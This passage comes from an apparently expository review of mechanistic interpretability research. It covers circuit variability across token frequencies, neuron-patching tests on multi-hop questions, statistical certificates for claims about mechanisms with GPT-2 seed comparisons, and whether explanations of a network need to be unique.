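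The circuits' connections varied with how common the tokens were, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These structural differences alone don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also worked. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens produced different circuits, so the search itself accounts for some of the variation.

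To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when the text contained one cue and to give a memorised answer when it contained another. In six models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result for common and rare tokens much more convincing, although the tests could have missed small differences in accuracy.

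The results also depended on which connections were kept with the circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and hid the differences between circuits.

Makou and colleagues describe the search as sampling from a class of interchangeable circuits. This supports the claim that rare and common tokens share a mechanism, but not that the model has only one way to copy. A model with both a previous-token circuit and pointer arithmetic could use both on every token, rare or common, so both would pass the transfer tests. Makou and colleagues also didn't compare token positions or features inside a component, where two induction algorithms could differ.

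Yavuz looked for alternative mechanisms in small groups of neurons. A model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* should answer "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, who the main character is, the model answered "Simba", the intermediate step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching neurons this way made the model rank the intermediate answer above the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

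Yavuz again tested every subset of each group. Changing the preference rarely required all 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Two separate subsets of neurons can each change a model's answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 higher than the alternative's, and patching any one neuron in a group of 12 reduces this lead by 0.4. Patching six reduces it by 2.4, so either half of the group can change the answer. If the lead is 4 instead, changing the answer takes 11 neurons, so the group can't contain two separate subsets that do it, even though each neuron does the same thing as before. In Yavuz's data the neurons' effects were roughly additive,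 so this simple account could explain much of the result. Even on this account, no single neuron in such a group is necessary for the change.

### What a finite experiment can certify

Even if two mechanisms predict different results, an experiment may be too small to tell them apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the experiment must be in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They consider claims that a quantity is above a threshold, such as "some pair of heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts". A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert such a claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it if it is false.

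The required number of trials depends on the information distance $D^*$ between the true mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big), \qquad \text{expected trials} \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's results under $\theta$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio from one trial. The researcher picks the best mix of experiments, and the bound depends on the falsifying mechanism that this mix separates least well from the true one.

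For an experiment that either succeeds or fails, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound gives:

| Success rate under the true mechanism | Under the nearest falsifying one | $D^*$ | Minimum expected trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 90.5% | 90% | 0.000141 | about 21,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row applies to prefix matching if the induction circuit and pointer arithmetic produce identical scores, in which case only a different kind of experiment can tell them apart. In an example from He and colleagues, two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, respond identically to every input, so observing inputs and outputs can never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

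### GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed

He and colleagues applied this framework to OpenAI's GPT-2 small and to five models with the same architecture from a Stanford project, which shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in their random seed. The models again had to complete sentences containing two names. At the last token, the researchers replaced some heads' outputs with those from a sentence that called for the other name. They counted the replacement as a success if the model then preferred the other name.

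| Model | Success with the best pair of heads | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Smallest set for over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
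| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models are 98.9–99.8% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two. The five seeds need different numbers of heads only at the stricter threshold. One of them went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

He and colleagues describe these as different circuits behind the same behaviour. The circuits do differ in their number of heads, but this is weak evidence of different algorithms, because two models could divide the same algorithm among different numbers of heads. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so only the layers can be compared across seeds. These are strikingly similar, with every seed model using one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. The interventions affected only the last token, so they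 wouldn't directly reveal a difference in heads that act earlier in the sentence, such as the induction heads in this circuit.

The researchers also audited seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down 223 claims beforehand and predicted how many trials each would take. They certified 220 of the claims, and for 89% of these the number of trials fell within the predicted range. Of three Qwen2.5 models that recall countries' capitals almost perfectly, the middle-sized one needed two heads at the 90% threshold and the other two needed three. The common practice is instead to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and compare them with the threshold. With 100 prompts per set of heads, this practice led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

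One example shows that some set of three heads is sufficient, and many such claims took a few hundred interventions. Showing that no pair is sufficient took far more, between about 110,000 and 330,000, because it requires testing every pair. Claiming that a component is necessary likewise means claiming that no alternative exists.

A certificate protects against a sample of prompts that is unrepresentative by chance, but not against a misleading intervention. Certifying that three heads suffice also doesn't show what information they carry or whether other sets of heads would work as well.

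### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues set out several responses to their findings. A pragmatic one is that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it doesn't matter that other explanations would work equally well. They read Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search as taking this view, since a direction that reliably changes the model's answer is useful even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

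Others may want a unique explanation because two incompatible accounts don't feel like understanding, and for them the existing criteria are too weak. Preferring the simplest circuit would help a little, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation either to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

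Finding a unique explanation may also be impossible. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different points but make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them. Explanations at different levels of detail can also be compatible, as the Chinese remainder account and the pizza algorithm are.

The pragmatic position is reasonable if its proponents specify what they need to predict. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, so either can be used to predict answers. But only the pizza formula predicts which sums the constant-attention model gets wrong once researchers remove all but one of its circles. Someone who wants to stop a model from copying by disabling a previous-token head also has to know whether the model can use pointer arithmetic instead. If two explanations make the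 same predictions about every possible intervention, there is no practical reason to choose between them.

An explanation can be useful for predicting a model's behaviour without showing that the components it names are necessary. For example, an induction circuit may predict the behaviour very well even if the model contains a second mechanism that could do the same job. In that case, the circuit's previous-token head isn't necessary for the behaviour.
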